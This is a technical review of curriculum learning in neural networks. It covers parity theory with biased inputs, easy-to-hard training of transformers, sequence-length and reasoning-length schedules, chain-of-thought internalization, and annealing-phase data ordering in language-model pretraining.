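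If every bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a learner picks four of the five relevant bits correctly, the product of its five bits matches the label exactly half the time, the same as if all five picks were wrong. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, explain that the learner therefore can't tell how close it is to the right set. Gradient descent has the same problem, because a partly correct set lowers the average loss no more than an entirely wrong one.

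A standard procedure for solving linear equations finds the relevant bits from about d examples. Neural networks can also learn parities of a few bits, but according to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), the number of training steps grows roughly as d to a power proportional to k.

The classic lower bounds show only that each algorithm fails on some parity, which may differ between algorithms. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that for any single parity above a minimum size, gradient descent with a little added noise learns nothing useful in a network with one hidden layer. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends this difficulty to other families of functions whose members are nearly independent of one another, unless the inputs come from a carefully chosen distribution.

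### How biased inputs reveal the relevant bits

Now suppose the bits are still independent, but each is +1 more often than −1, with mean μ. The learner can test whether a bit affects the label by multiplying the two and averaging the product over many examples.

If the bit is relevant, it is already a factor in the label, and multiplying by it again cancels it because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. This leaves the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits, whose average is μ^(k−1). If the bit is irrelevant, multiplying by it adds a new factor, and the average is μ^(k+1). The table gives both values for k = 5.

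| Mean of each bit, μ | Share of bits that are −1 | Relevant bit, μ⁴ | Irrelevant bit, μ⁶ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.125 |
| 0.98 | 1% | 0.922 | 0.886 | 0.037 |

At μ = 0.9, a few thousand examples are enough to tell the two kinds of bit apart. At μ = 0, both averages are zero, so comparing them is useless. The gap between the averages also shrinks toward zero as μ approaches 1, because nearly every input is then a string of +1s with the label +1. The gap is widest at μ = √((k − 1)/(k + 1)), which is 0.82 for k = 5 and 0.95 for k = 20.

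*Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves that the bias can be random instead of carefully chosen. When each of the d input bits has its own random bias, about d² examples are enough to learn a function of k of those bits, for fixed k. With uniform inputs, the hardest such functions require about d^(k−1) examples.

Biased inputs are easy to learn from, but a network needs more than these to learn the whole function. At μ = 0.9, a typical string of 100 bits contains about five −1s, while a uniform string contains about 50. Cornacchia and Mossel trained ordinary networks on biased inputs until the training loss was close to zero, and the networks still made errors on uniform inputs. They therefore proposed a curriculum that uses biased inputs to find the relevant bits and then uniform inputs to learn the whole function.

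### Theorems on parity curricula

Cornacchia and Mossel proved that a two-layer network trained in this way can learn the parity of any even number k of the d input bits. In the more efficient version, computation grows as d³k⁸, apart from logarithmic factors. With uniform inputs alone, gradient methods of limited precision need at least d^(ck) computations for some constant c, so the exponent grows with k.

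The theorem has restrictive conditions. The starting weights and learning rates are chosen to suit the proof, and the layers are trained separately, the first in a single step on a very large batch. The d³k⁸ version also uses an unusual loss that subtracts the average label and the average prediction. With a more standard loss, the bound is d¹⁹, which is 10³⁸ for 100 bits.

Ordinary training also benefited, however. Cornacchia and Mossel trained a network with 100 hidden units on the parity of 20 bits out of 100, starting with biased inputs (μ = 0.95). On uniform inputs, the target distribution, its accuracy stayed at chance throughout the biased stage, then improved rapidly once uniform training began. It had learned the parity after 16,000 epochs, while a network trained only on uniform inputs was still at chance after 25,000.

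Cornacchia and Mossel also proved that, for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, noisy gradient descent fails to learn some Hamming mixture. A Hamming mixture is a function that equals one parity when the share of +1 bits is below some threshold and a different parity when it is above. If the biased inputs all fall on one side of the threshold, the learner finds the bits for the wrong parity. They conjecture that changing the bias gradually would work, because it would pass through every share of +1s.

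In these theorems, a teacher supplies examples with any bias on request, while the baseline gets no biased examples. The theorems therefore show that easy data helps, but not that it helps to put it first. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) gives both learners the same dataset. A small share ρ of its inputs are sparse, meaning they contain few −1s, and the rest are uniform. The curriculum identifies the sparse inputs by counting −1s and trains on them first, then on the whole dataset. Standard training draws from the whole dataset throughout.

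Random order makes the useful signal harder to detect because it mixes sparse inputs with the rest of the data. At μ = 0.9 and k = 5, the gap between relevant and irrelevant bits is 0.125 on sparse inputs. If sparse inputs make up 1 percent of the data, the gap over the whole dataset is 0.00125. This gap is 100 times smaller, so detecting it takes about 10,000 times as many examples.

Abbe and colleagues proved two results, which hold for large d and leave out constants and logarithmic factors:

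- With the curriculum, a two-layer network learns any parity of k bits in about d steps, where k is fixed and ρ is at most about 1/√d.
- Without it, no fully connected network with about d parameters can do so in fewer than about d^(1+δ) steps, if k is at least 6 and ρ is about 1/d^(3+δ) for some δ above zero.

The second result also assumes noisy gradients and batches of at least 1/ρ² examples. With δ = 1, the curriculum takes about d steps and standard training takes at least d². The separation is real but much smaller than in the earlier theorems, and it occurs in an extreme setting. With 100-bit inputs, one input in 100 million would be sparse, and each batch would hold about 10¹⁶ examples.

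Both learners use the same dataset, but for the same number of steps, the curriculum trains on far more sparse inputs, so its advantage could come from exposure instead of order. Experiments by Abbe and colleagues suggest this. They trained a network with four hidden layers on a parity of five bits out of 100, with μ = 0.98. The number of steps needed with the curriculum did not depend on ρ, the share of sparse inputs, while standard training needed more steps as ρ fell. When half of the inputs were sparse, the curriculum took longer than standard training. A team with few sparse inputs might therefore do as well by drawing them more often throughout training.

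The benefit also varied among functions that add two products of bits. The curriculum helped the network learn the sum of a five-bit product and half of a six-bit product that included the same five bits. When the six-bit product used six other bits, the curriculum helped the network learn only the five-bit product. It hardly helped when one of the products had just two bits, because a network can learn such a product quickly anyway.

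### When a learner forgets the easy stage

In the parity curriculum, the easy stage has a lasting effect because the network still encodes which bits matter. Saglietti and colleagues studied a simpler network in which that effect can disappear. Their student network is a perceptron similar to the one in Bengio and colleagues' experiment. Half of its inputs are irrelevant to the label. These irrelevant inputs are zero in easy examples but vary as much as the relevant ones in hard examples.

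When the student used each example once, easy-first order beat random order for every dataset size tested, as long as each order had its own best settings. Hard-first order did even better, but only for small datasets with few easy examples. When the student started with large weights, however, hard-first order often did best. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that such differences in settings could explain some of the conflicting advice on which order to use.

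The benefit disappeared when the student trained to convergence in each stage, because its loss is convex and only the last stage's data then matter. Saglietti and colleagues therefore added a penalty that ties the second stage to the solution of the first:

new loss = loss on the second stage's data + (γ/2) · ‖w − w₁‖².

Here w stands for the current weights, w₁ for the weights at the end of the first stage, and γ for the strength of the penalty. Suppose there is one weight, the easy stage ended at w₁ = 1, and the loss on the hard data is ½(w − 2)². Without the penalty, the second stage ends at 2 regardless of where the first stage ended. With γ = 1, it ends at 1.5, halfway between the two solutions.

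With γ tuned, easy-first training gave the most accurate student in nearly all cases. Hard-first training came second, and training on everything at once came last. Both staged schedules beat the baseline, so part of the gain must come from separating the two kinds of data and linking the stages, regardless of order. The staged schedules also had an extra setting to tune.

The gain was largest when only a small fraction of the inputs were relevant and a similar fraction of the examples were easy. The student could then learn from the easy examples which inputs to ignore. When more than half of the inputs were relevant, training in two stages could lower accuracy because it split the information in the data between them. Saglietti and colleagues point to a similar pattern in an experiment on people, who gained nothing from a curriculum when every feature mattered but gained a lot when three-quarters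 of the features were irrelevant.

### Large networks need less help

A non-convex loss can preserve the effect of early examples without any penalty, because different starting points can lead to different final solutions. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues analysed an XOR-based case. The data form four clusters, and clusters on opposite sides of the centre share a label. Many irrelevant inputs add noise. A two-layer network needs at least four hidden units, one for each cluster. It often fails with exactly four, because two units may settle on the same cluster and leave another uncovered.

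In easy examples, the clusters lie up to three times as far from the centre, so they stand out from the noise. The curriculum put the easy examples in the first tenth of training, starting with the easiest, while the random-order baseline scattered the same examples throughout. Both schedules therefore had the same number of examples at each difficulty, a control that the parity theorems lack.

In this model, order alone can improve the final result. At moderate noise, a four-unit network reached a lower final loss and covered more clusters with the curriculum than without it, and the advantage persisted with longer training. When the number of easy examples stayed at 1,000 while the total grew, scattering them through training became no better than leaving them out, but placing them first still helped. Easy examples have the most effect before the hidden units have settled on a cluster.

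No schedule worked at very high noise. At very low noise, the curriculum could make the final result worse, because a little noise helps units leave a bad starting position.

The benefit also vanished as the network grew, because with many hidden units, some are likely to start near each cluster. This fits Wu and colleagues' null result with a large image classifier. It also fits experiments by Weinshall and colleagues, in which a curriculum improved the final accuracy of a network with 4,557 parameters but not that of one with 1.2 million. However, Weinshall and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for each schedule.

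Sarao Mannelli and colleagues tested the prediction on photographs made harder with noise or distracting borders. In sufficiently wide networks, adding more units or filters reduced the curriculum's advantage. They suggest that curricula can still help very large language models because the tasks are hard even relative to the models' size, but they did not test this.

### Composed functions in transformers

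Reasoning often requires several steps, each using the result of the last. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a simple version of this problem for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The task uses N items and k pairs of permutations, which are rules for rearranging the items. One permutation in each pair is hidden and stays the same for every example, so the network has to learn it. The other is written out in the input and changes with each example.

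For example, suppose k = 2 and the starting item is 1. The first hidden permutation sends 1 to 3, and the first written one sends 3 to 2. The second hidden permutation sends 2 to 4, and the second written one sends 4 to 1, so the answer is 1. The network receives only the starting item, the written permutations and the final answer.

As with parity, a learner that has only some of the hidden permutations does no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound for statistical query learners, which access the data only through averages of limited precision. Gradient descent behaves much like such a learner. If the learner trains only on chains of the full length k, either the number of queries or their precision must grow exponentially with k. By a standard rule of thumb, this means exponentially many steps or examples. Yet far fewer examples, about Nk, contain enough information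 to determine the hidden permutations.

Wang and colleagues removed this obstacle by training a transformer on chains of length 1, then 2, 4 and so on up to k. The first layer learns single steps, and each later layer joins two chains from the layer before, so a chain of eight comes from two chains of four. They proved that about k⁴N⁶ examples per stage are enough. Doubling k therefore multiplies the number of examples by 16, whereas it would square a number that grew exponentially with k.

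Wang and colleagues also proved that the network can learn from a mixture of lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on, with the same bound on the number of examples. A layer gets almost no useful gradient until the layer before it has learned its part, so the layers learn one after another, from short chains to long ones, even though the mixture never changes. For this task, the proofs show that easy examples are needed, but not that presenting them first helps.

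An experiment with a more standard transformer supports the same conclusion. The model learned chains of length 4 when trained on a uniform mixture of 100,000 chains of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but failed to learn them when trained only on chains of length 4.

The guarantees cover an unusually simple transformer with only attention layers, which copy information between positions in the input. Wang and colleagues fixed some of its weights in advance to suit the task, and the length k must be a power of two. Most proofs about curricula also apply only to very specific problems or network designs, as *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) notes.

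Mixing easy and hard problems may work less well when the data lack problems of intermediate difficulty. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed transformers that learn multi-step tasks by reinforcement learning, rewarded only for a correct final answer. When the mixture rises smoothly in difficulty, progress on easier problems makes slightly harder ones learnable, so the model learns them in order of difficulty without a schedule. When difficulty jumps sharply, training stalls for long periods before performance improves again. If this carries over to real models, adding problems of intermediate difficulty could help more than reordering the existing ones.

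## Short sequences first: length schedules for transformers and their reasoning

Wang and colleagues' transformer learned short chains of steps before long ones. Length is also a natural measure of difficulty for language models, because a long text has more places where the relevant information could be, and a long solution has more steps where the model can make a mistake. But longer sequences take more computation, so training on short ones first can save computation even if the model learns nothing extra from the order.

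### What length costs

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the number of tokens it can use at once. In its attention layers, each token draws on every earlier token in the window, so the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. A sequence of 8,192 tokens has about 33.6 million pairs, while the same text cut into eight sequences of 1,024 tokens has about 4.2 million in total.

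The total saving is smaller because attention is only part of the work. In *Dataset Decomposition*, Pouransari, Li and colleagues (2024) timed the training steps of a billion-parameter model, with the same number of tokens in each step. A step took 304 milliseconds with sequences of 8,192 tokens and 234 with sequences of 1,024. If a team uses the short sequences for the first half of its steps and the long ones for the second half, the average step takes 269 milliseconds, so the team can train on 13 percent more tokens in the time of an all-long run. If its model then performs better than one trained only on long sequences for the same time, the extra tokens could be the whole reason. Comparing the models after equal numbers of tokens rules out that explanation.

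Short sequences are harder in one respect, because they give the model less context for predicting the next token. A model trained only on long sequences still gets some practice with short contexts, because it predicts every token from the ones before it, and tokens near the start have few before them.

### From BERT to sequence-length warmup

BERT, a language model from 2018, was trained on sequences of 128 tokens and then on sequences of 512. *Shortformer* (2020) tested a similar two-stage schedule on a model with 247 million parameters. Using shorter sequences for the first half of training improved the final perplexity at every starting length tested, from 32 to 256 tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

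Li, Zhang and He (2021), in *The Stability-Efficiency Dilemma*, replaced the single jump with a gradual rise, which they called sequence-length warmup. At step t, the length is

start + (end − start) · min(t/T, 1),

where T is the number of steps the rise takes. They wanted to train copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with larger batches and higher learning rates. These settings shorten training but can make the loss suddenly jump. The table shows results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters after 157 billion tokens. A spike is a step on which the loss was more than 1.2 times its lowest value so far, and accuracy is for predicting the last word of a passage. The large-batch runs also used four times the learning rate.

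| Schedule | Spikes | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch, full length | 114 | 13.89 | 57.3% |
| Small batch, length warmup | 0 | 13.88 | 57.9% |
| Large batch, full length | 1,381 | 14.76 | 55.1% |
| Large batch, two lengths as in *Shortformer* | 219 | 14.14 | 57.2% |
| Large batch, reached gradually at full length | 1,179 | 14.21 | 56.4% |
| Large batch, length warmup | 0 | 13.72 | 58.5% |

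With small batches, warmup barely changed the final model. Its main benefit was making the faster settings usable, which cut training time from 341 hours to 155. Warmup puts fewer tokens in each early batch, so the model gets more updates from the same number of tokens. The run in which batch size gradually increased had just as many updates but did worse, so the extra updates can't explain the whole gain.

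Li, Zhang and He linked the spikes to gradient variance, which they measured with Adam's running average of squared gradients. Its largest values jumped when the loss did, and warmup removed those jumps. The correlation was only 0.26, however, and they acknowledge that it doesn't prove cause. They got stronger evidence by alternating lengths, using 128-token sequences for 900 of every 1,000 steps and 1,024-token sequences for the other 100. Most of the spikes came when the long sequences began, and most were in the first 5,000 steps. A run with only 128-token sequences didn't have this problem. Long sequences seem to be most disruptive early in training, but the reason is still unclear.

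### Does the order of lengths matter?

Pouransari and colleagues ran one of the best-controlled tests of length order. They cut each document into pieces whose lengths are powers of two, so a document of 1,300 tokens becomes pieces of 1,024, 256, 16 and 4. Each batch contains pieces of one length. For every schedule in the table, they trained a billion-parameter model on the same 103 billion tokens, divided equally among six lengths from 256 to 8,192. The short-first schedules shown favour each length by a factor of two over the next longer one. The eight-cycle version repeats the progression eight times, with different text each time. The first score is the average over 14 standard tests, and the second is for questions that come with 10 to 30 documents, one of which contains the answer.

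| Schedule | Standard tests | Multi-document questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.8 | 23.0 |
| Short first, one cycle | 54.0 | 25.9 |
| Short first, eight cycles | 54.4 | 28.0 |
| Long first, one cycle | 50.3 | 19.6 |

Since the pieces were the same, neither exposure nor total computation can explain these differences. On standard tests, one short-first cycle gained only 0.2 points over random order, which is within the usual variation between runs. The gain on multi-document questions was larger, but the model had seen mostly long text just before the test. The long-first schedule was more extreme than the short-first ones in the table, favouring longer pieces by a factor of 100 at each step. A short-first schedule with the same factor scored 54.1 and 27.0.

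The paper's main result is that a smaller model reached the ordinary method's best accuracy six times faster. On standard tests, most of the improvement came from the new pieces rather than the curriculum. With the billion-parameter model, the ordinary method, which joins unrelated documents and cuts the result into 8,192-token sequences, scored 51.5. Using the new pieces in random order added 2.3 points, and the eight-cycle schedule added another 0.6. On multi-document questions, the ordinary method scored 24.4, slightly above the new pieces in random order, so the whole gain came from the schedule.

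Document length can vary with subject, since books are longer than web comments, so training on short documents first can also change the order of subjects. *SkyLadder* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by leaving the text in its usual order and changing only how much earlier text the model could use. It divided each sequence into blocks and let tokens draw only on earlier tokens in the same block. The blocks grew from 32 to 8,192 tokens over the first 64 billion of 100 billion training tokens.

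This schedule raised a billion-parameter model's average on standard tests from 52.5 to 55.2 and on long-context tests from 11.1 to 12.3. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points on both. The schedule also cut training time by 13 percent, or 22 percent with a final window of 32,768. On a noisier set of web text, however, standard scores rose by 3.7 points while long-context scores fell by 1.0.

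Zhu and colleagues also reversed the growth phase, then trained on full windows for the last 36 billion tokens as before. The reversed schedule scored 52.6 and 10.7, about the same as no schedule. This is good evidence that short windows help most at the start, although the jump from tiny windows to full ones may also have hurt the reversed run. In a smaller model, growing the windows several times gave almost the same loss as growing them once.

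Part of the benefit may come from blocking attention between unrelated documents. When the baseline already did this, the schedule's gain on standard tests shrank from 2.7 points to 0.5, though its gain on long-context tests stayed at 1.2.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, offer another reason why short windows might help. If the information needed for a prediction is already in the context, the model has less need to store it in its parameters. They trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books. Scores on language understanding and multiple-choice questions peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and then fell. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that their schedule raised accuracy from 9.0 to 13.2 percent on factual questions asked without any supporting text. But Uzunoglu and colleagues kept each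 model's window fixed throughout training, so their results don't show whether it helps to use short windows first.

### Extending the context late

Developers of open models often train mostly on short windows and lengthen them near the end. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) follows the recipe of Olmo 3, an open model, at a smaller scale, with 140 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining and then 10 billion with windows of 64,000 tokens. The learning rate falls to zero during the second stage. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) uses 100 billion tokens with windows of 4,000 tokens and then 8 billion with windows of 256,000. In both cases, about 7 percent of the tokens come in long windows, so most of the training takes less compute per token. Neither paper tests this two-stage order against others.

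Zhu and colleagues compared late extension with gradual growth. Their late-extension model trained on 4,096-token windows for 97 billion tokens, then on 32,768-token windows for the last 3 billion. It scored 2.7 on long-context tests, while gradual growth scored 13.5 and training on full windows throughout scored 9.7. The last stage may have been too short, since it covered only 3 percent of the training tokens. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) studies how long such a stage should last, and continues one run to about 120 long-context tokens per parameter.

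Extension can also weaken a model's other abilities. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that the long-context versions of Olmo 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 consistently scored below the short-context versions on ordinary tests, despite having trained on more data. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, scores before extension were mostly poor predictors of long-context scores afterwards.

### Raising the limit on written reasoning

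Reasoning models write out their working before giving an answer. During reinforcement learning, the model tries each problem several times. Limiting the length of each attempt controls how much compute training uses, but it also changes the reward, because an answer that runs past the limit usually counts as wrong. A low limit therefore pushes the model to be brief.

Luo, Tan and colleagues used this method in early 2025 to train DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. They set the limit at 8,000 tokens, then raised it to 16,000 at step 1,040 and 24,000 at step 1,520. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 28.8 to 43.1 percent. Training took 3,800 GPU-hours. They estimated that copying an earlier recipe, which had a limit of at least 32,000 tokens, would take 70,000. But that recipe ran for about 8,000 steps and DeepScaleR's for about 1,750, so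 training for fewer steps could account for more than a factor of four of the saving.

Some of the early progress was recovery from the drop in accuracy that the limit had caused. *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, a published description of the model, reports that accuracy under the first limit began at only 22.9 percent and reached 33 percent by the end of that stage.

Comparisons with longer starting limits suggest that staging mainly saves computation. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, found that it substantially reduced computation early in training without holding back later improvement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that an 8,000-token stage lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4 to 44.6 percent, but that the model then improved faster under a 16,000-token limit than one that had skipped the first stage. During the first stage, its answers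 had shrunk from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, which left more room for hard problems. But the staged model also had more training in total, so the comparison can't show that the low limit caused the faster improvement.

To test the effect of truncation, He, Liu and colleagues tried ignoring cut-off answers in the first stage instead of penalizing them. Ignoring them gave no better results at a limit of 32,000 tokens, and penalizing them used fewer tokens. However, *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, which describes a related coding model, credits ignoring cut-off answers with helping that model use 64,000 tokens after training with at most 32,000.

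*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a rising limit isn't necessary. It started from the same model as DeepScaleR but kept the limit at 16,000 tokens throughout. The resulting model averaged 54.9 percent on nine mathematics tests, compared with 44.9 for DeepScaleR and 53.1 for ProRL-V2, which went through nine stages and used about twice as much computation as JustRL. Its answers also shrank from at least 7,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000, although the limit never changed. The comparison with DeepScaleR is uneven because JustRL trained on about five times as many problems, counting repeats. These studies support the claim that rising limits save computation, but none of them isolates a benefit from the order.

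### Matching the limit to the problem

A low limit can also teach a model to commit to an answer too soon. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted models that keep improving when they get more tokens than they had in training. Such a model has to try an approach, check it and try another, all within one answer. If hard problems come with a low limit, the model gets no reward for doing this.

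They first trained on easy problems with different limits. The model trained at 4,000 tokens did best when tested at 4,000 but gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000. Training at 16,000 made learning less reliable, and the resulting model did worse at that length than one trained at 8,000. Setlur and colleagues therefore choose the smallest limit B, from those long enough for a typical answer, that satisfies

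accuracy at 2B ≤ κ · accuracy at B,

with κ = 1.2. Suppose a model solves 30 percent of problems with 4,000 tokens, 40 percent with 8,000 and 44 percent with 16,000. Doubling the first limit multiplies accuracy by 1.33, so 4,000 is too low. Doubling the second multiplies it by 1.1, so the rule selects 8,000.

Their final recipe trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones with a limit of 16,000. Accuracy rose from 35.5 to 43.8 percent on AIME 2025 and from 22.2 to 24.7 percent on HMMT 2025, another competition. The model kept improving when allowed up to 32,000 tokens at test time, twice its highest training limit. In a number puzzle called Countdown, raising the difficulty and the token limit together also worked better than raising only the limit.

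That supports matching the token limit to the problem's difficulty, but this doesn't require a curriculum, since a trainer could mix easy problems at 8,000 tokens with hard ones at 16,000 throughout training. Without a comparison to that mix, the gain could come from the matching alone.

*Reasoning Cache* (2026) trains a model over several short turns in which it continues from a summary of its earlier work. This did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning, so raising the length limit isn't the only way to prepare a model for longer reasoning.

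### Removing the written steps

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, shortened the model's reasoning until none was left. Their method, stepwise internalization, is closer to scaffolding than to an easy-to-hard ordering of problems. The problems stay the same, and the model gradually loses the help of its written steps:

1. Train the model to write the full working and the answer. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360.
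2. Delete the first few tokens of the working from the training examples, and train the model to produce the rest.
3. Keep deleting from the front until only the problem and the answer remain.

They used GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, and removed eight tokens per pass through the data. The table shows how often the model got the whole product right.

| Digits in each number | Full working | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed |
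|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

On nine-digit problems, the model answered 11 times as fast as one that wrote out its working. The model trained only on answers never saw the intermediate steps, so its failure doesn't show that the steps had to be removed gradually. An earlier method is a better comparison because it also learned from written steps, but by transferring them from a teacher model's internal states. It reached 97 percent accuracy on four-digit problems and only 10 percent on five-digit ones.

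The pace and direction of removal mattered too. With seven digits, training failed when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per pass instead of eight, and removing steps from the end worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. They suggest early steps are easier to internalize because the model can spread that work over all the input tokens. Each removal also changed the loss abruptly, so they had to reset Adam's running averages and occasionally remove extra tokens ahead of schedule. Even then, one nine-digit run succeeded and another failed, though they differed only in their random seed.

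The method was less effective on school word problems. Mistral 7B solved 51 percent after gradual removal, 38 percent when trained on answers only and 68 percent with written working. For Phi-3, the figures were 31, 28 and 74 percent. GPT-2 Small still needed some written steps to multiply 11-digit numbers, but when it kept only some of them, it stayed above 70 percent accuracy at four times the speed. The multiplication tests used numbers of the same length as in training, so they don't show whether the model could multiply longer ones. Longer working also needs more rounds of removal, and the finished model leaves no written reasoning to inspect.

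*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a faster schedule for parity. The written steps form a tree in which the model multiplies pairs of relevant bits, then pairs of those products, until one number remains. The schedule removes these steps one level at a time. With 64 relevant bits, the tree has 63 products but only six levels, so training needs far fewer stages than if it removed the products one by one.

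## Ordering data in language-model pretraining, from early null results to annealing phases

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Researchers have tried starting this stage with easy text, judging difficulty by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how well another model predicts each sentence. The earliest tests showed little benefit. Meanwhile, developers of larger models adopted a different order, saving their best data for the end.

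### Early tests on small models

*Curriculum learning for language modeling* (Campos, 2021) trained ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, on two sets of Wikipedia articles with 2.5 million and 104 million tokens. Training started with easy sentences and gradually added harder ones to the pool, as in Platanios and colleagues' translation curricula. Campos tried six difficulty scores, including sentence length, word rarity and the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree. One control added sentences in random order, and another used the curriculum code but made all the sentences available from the start.

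Campos then tested the models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. With the small training set, ordinary training scored 0.59 and most of the curricula scored between 0.61 and 0.63. But the random-order pool scored 0.61 and the control with all the data scored 0.62, so the difficulty scores contributed little or nothing. With the larger set, ordinary training scored highest at 0.67, and the rest scored between 0.64 and 0.66.

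These results are weak evidence against curricula, because the curriculum code seems to have harmed the models. On the small set, ordinary training reached a perplexity of 151, while the control, which had all the data available and no curriculum, got down only to 770. The control differed from ordinary training mainly in how the code drew sentences and padded them to a fixed length. On the larger set, ordinary training reached 36, and none of the curricula got below 1,000.

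The BabyLM Challenge tested curriculum learning more broadly. Teams in this competition trained language models on 10 million or 100 million words of text like the language children encounter. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *Call for Papers*, named curriculum learning as one of the approaches they hoped to see, and it became the most popular, with 13 of the 31 teams trying some version. One entry, *CLIMB* (2023), limited the model's vocabulary early in training. Another, *Can training neural language models on a curriculum with developmentally plausible data* (2023), scored difficulty with teacher language models. It warns that a teacher gives inaccurate scores for sentences it has trained on, and that a single teacher's scores are noisy.

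*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) concluded that most of the 13 independent attempts at curriculum learning brought no consistent improvement across the evaluation tasks, although one curriculum model did well. Teams chose their own models and settings, so counting entries can't isolate the effect of order. Still, these were small models trained on little data, the conditions in which earlier work on images suggested curricula were most likely to help.

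### The annealing phase

Large-scale developers became interested in data order through their work on learning-rate schedules. The usual cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run, so developers must fix its length in advance. In *MiniCPM*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) proposed a warmup-stable-decay schedule for two small language models. The learning rate rises briefly, stays at its peak for most of training, and falls only at the end. Developers can continue the stable stage for as long as they have data and start the decay from any point in it.

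In tests with a 36-million-parameter model, the loss fell slowly during the stable stage, then dropped sharply once the learning rate began to decay. The final loss was equal to or lower than with a cosine schedule of the same length. Decaying the learning rate over the last 10 percent of the tokens was enough, but 2.5 percent was too short.

A likely explanation is that large steps keep the parameters jumping around a good solution without settling into it. Measurements by Hu and colleagues fit this. As the learning rate decayed, the weights changed less at each step but the loss fell faster, and successive gradients began to point in similar directions.

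If the model settles while the learning rate decays, the data it sees then should strongly influence where it settles. Little training follows to overwrite what the model learns from late data, and that training takes small steps. Scarcity is a practical reason to save good mathematical text or worked solutions for this phase, since spreading a small collection over a run of unknown length could mean repeating it many times.

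Hu and colleagues therefore used ordinary web text and code in the stable stage, then mixed in high-quality text and instruction data (questions or requests paired with good answers) during the decay. They then fine-tuned every model on instruction data alone. The table shows scores on tests of Chinese knowledge (C-Eval), English knowledge (MMLU), school word problems (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH).

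| Parameters | Data during decay | Fine-tuning tokens | C-Eval | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 billion | ordinary | 4 billion | 40.0 | 44.6 | 27.7 | 5.1 |
| 2.4 billion | with selected data | 4 billion | 52.6 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 5.4 |
| 1.2 billion | ordinary | 6 billion | 40.9 | 47.9 | 34.2 | 7.9 |
| 1.2 billion | ordinary | 12 billion | 41.2 | 47.9 | 34.4 | 7.3 |
| 1.2 billion | with selected data | 6 billion | 49.1 | 49.6 | 31.8 | 10.5 |

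Doubling the fine-tuning made almost no difference, so extra instruction data at that stage can't replace selected data during the decay. The gains were uneven, and the smaller model got worse at word problems. The comparison also lacks the most important control for testing order, a model trained on the same selected data spread throughout pretraining. The selected data may have helped simply because the other models were trained on less of it.

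Many developers now use some form of this phase, which they call annealing or mid-training. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* describes two examples from the open OLMo family. OLMo 2 was trained in a long first stage and a shorter second stage with more high-quality sources, and Olmo 3 adds the long-context stage described earlier.

### Difficulty, quality and closeness to the test

Annealing data may well be harder than ordinary web pages, since a mathematical proof is harder to follow than a shopping site. But it is usually also cleaner and more like the questions in standard tests, and either of these differences could explain a gain from annealing even if difficulty contributed nothing.

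*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, shows that annealing on problems similar to those in a test can substantially improve a model's score. Meta added the training problems from GSM8K and MATH to the annealing phase, then measured performance on held-out problems from the same two collections. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0 percent on GSM8K and 6.4 percent on MATH, but the 405-billion-parameter model's improvements were negligible. Meta suggests that the larger model could already reason well enough without practising on that kind of problem.

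The smaller model's gain is therefore weak evidence on whether hard data belong at the end of training. The model had just trained on problems from the same collection as the test, and might have gained as much from easy ones. Meta kept benchmark training sets out of the annealing data for the released models so that the benchmarks would still measure how well the models generalize.

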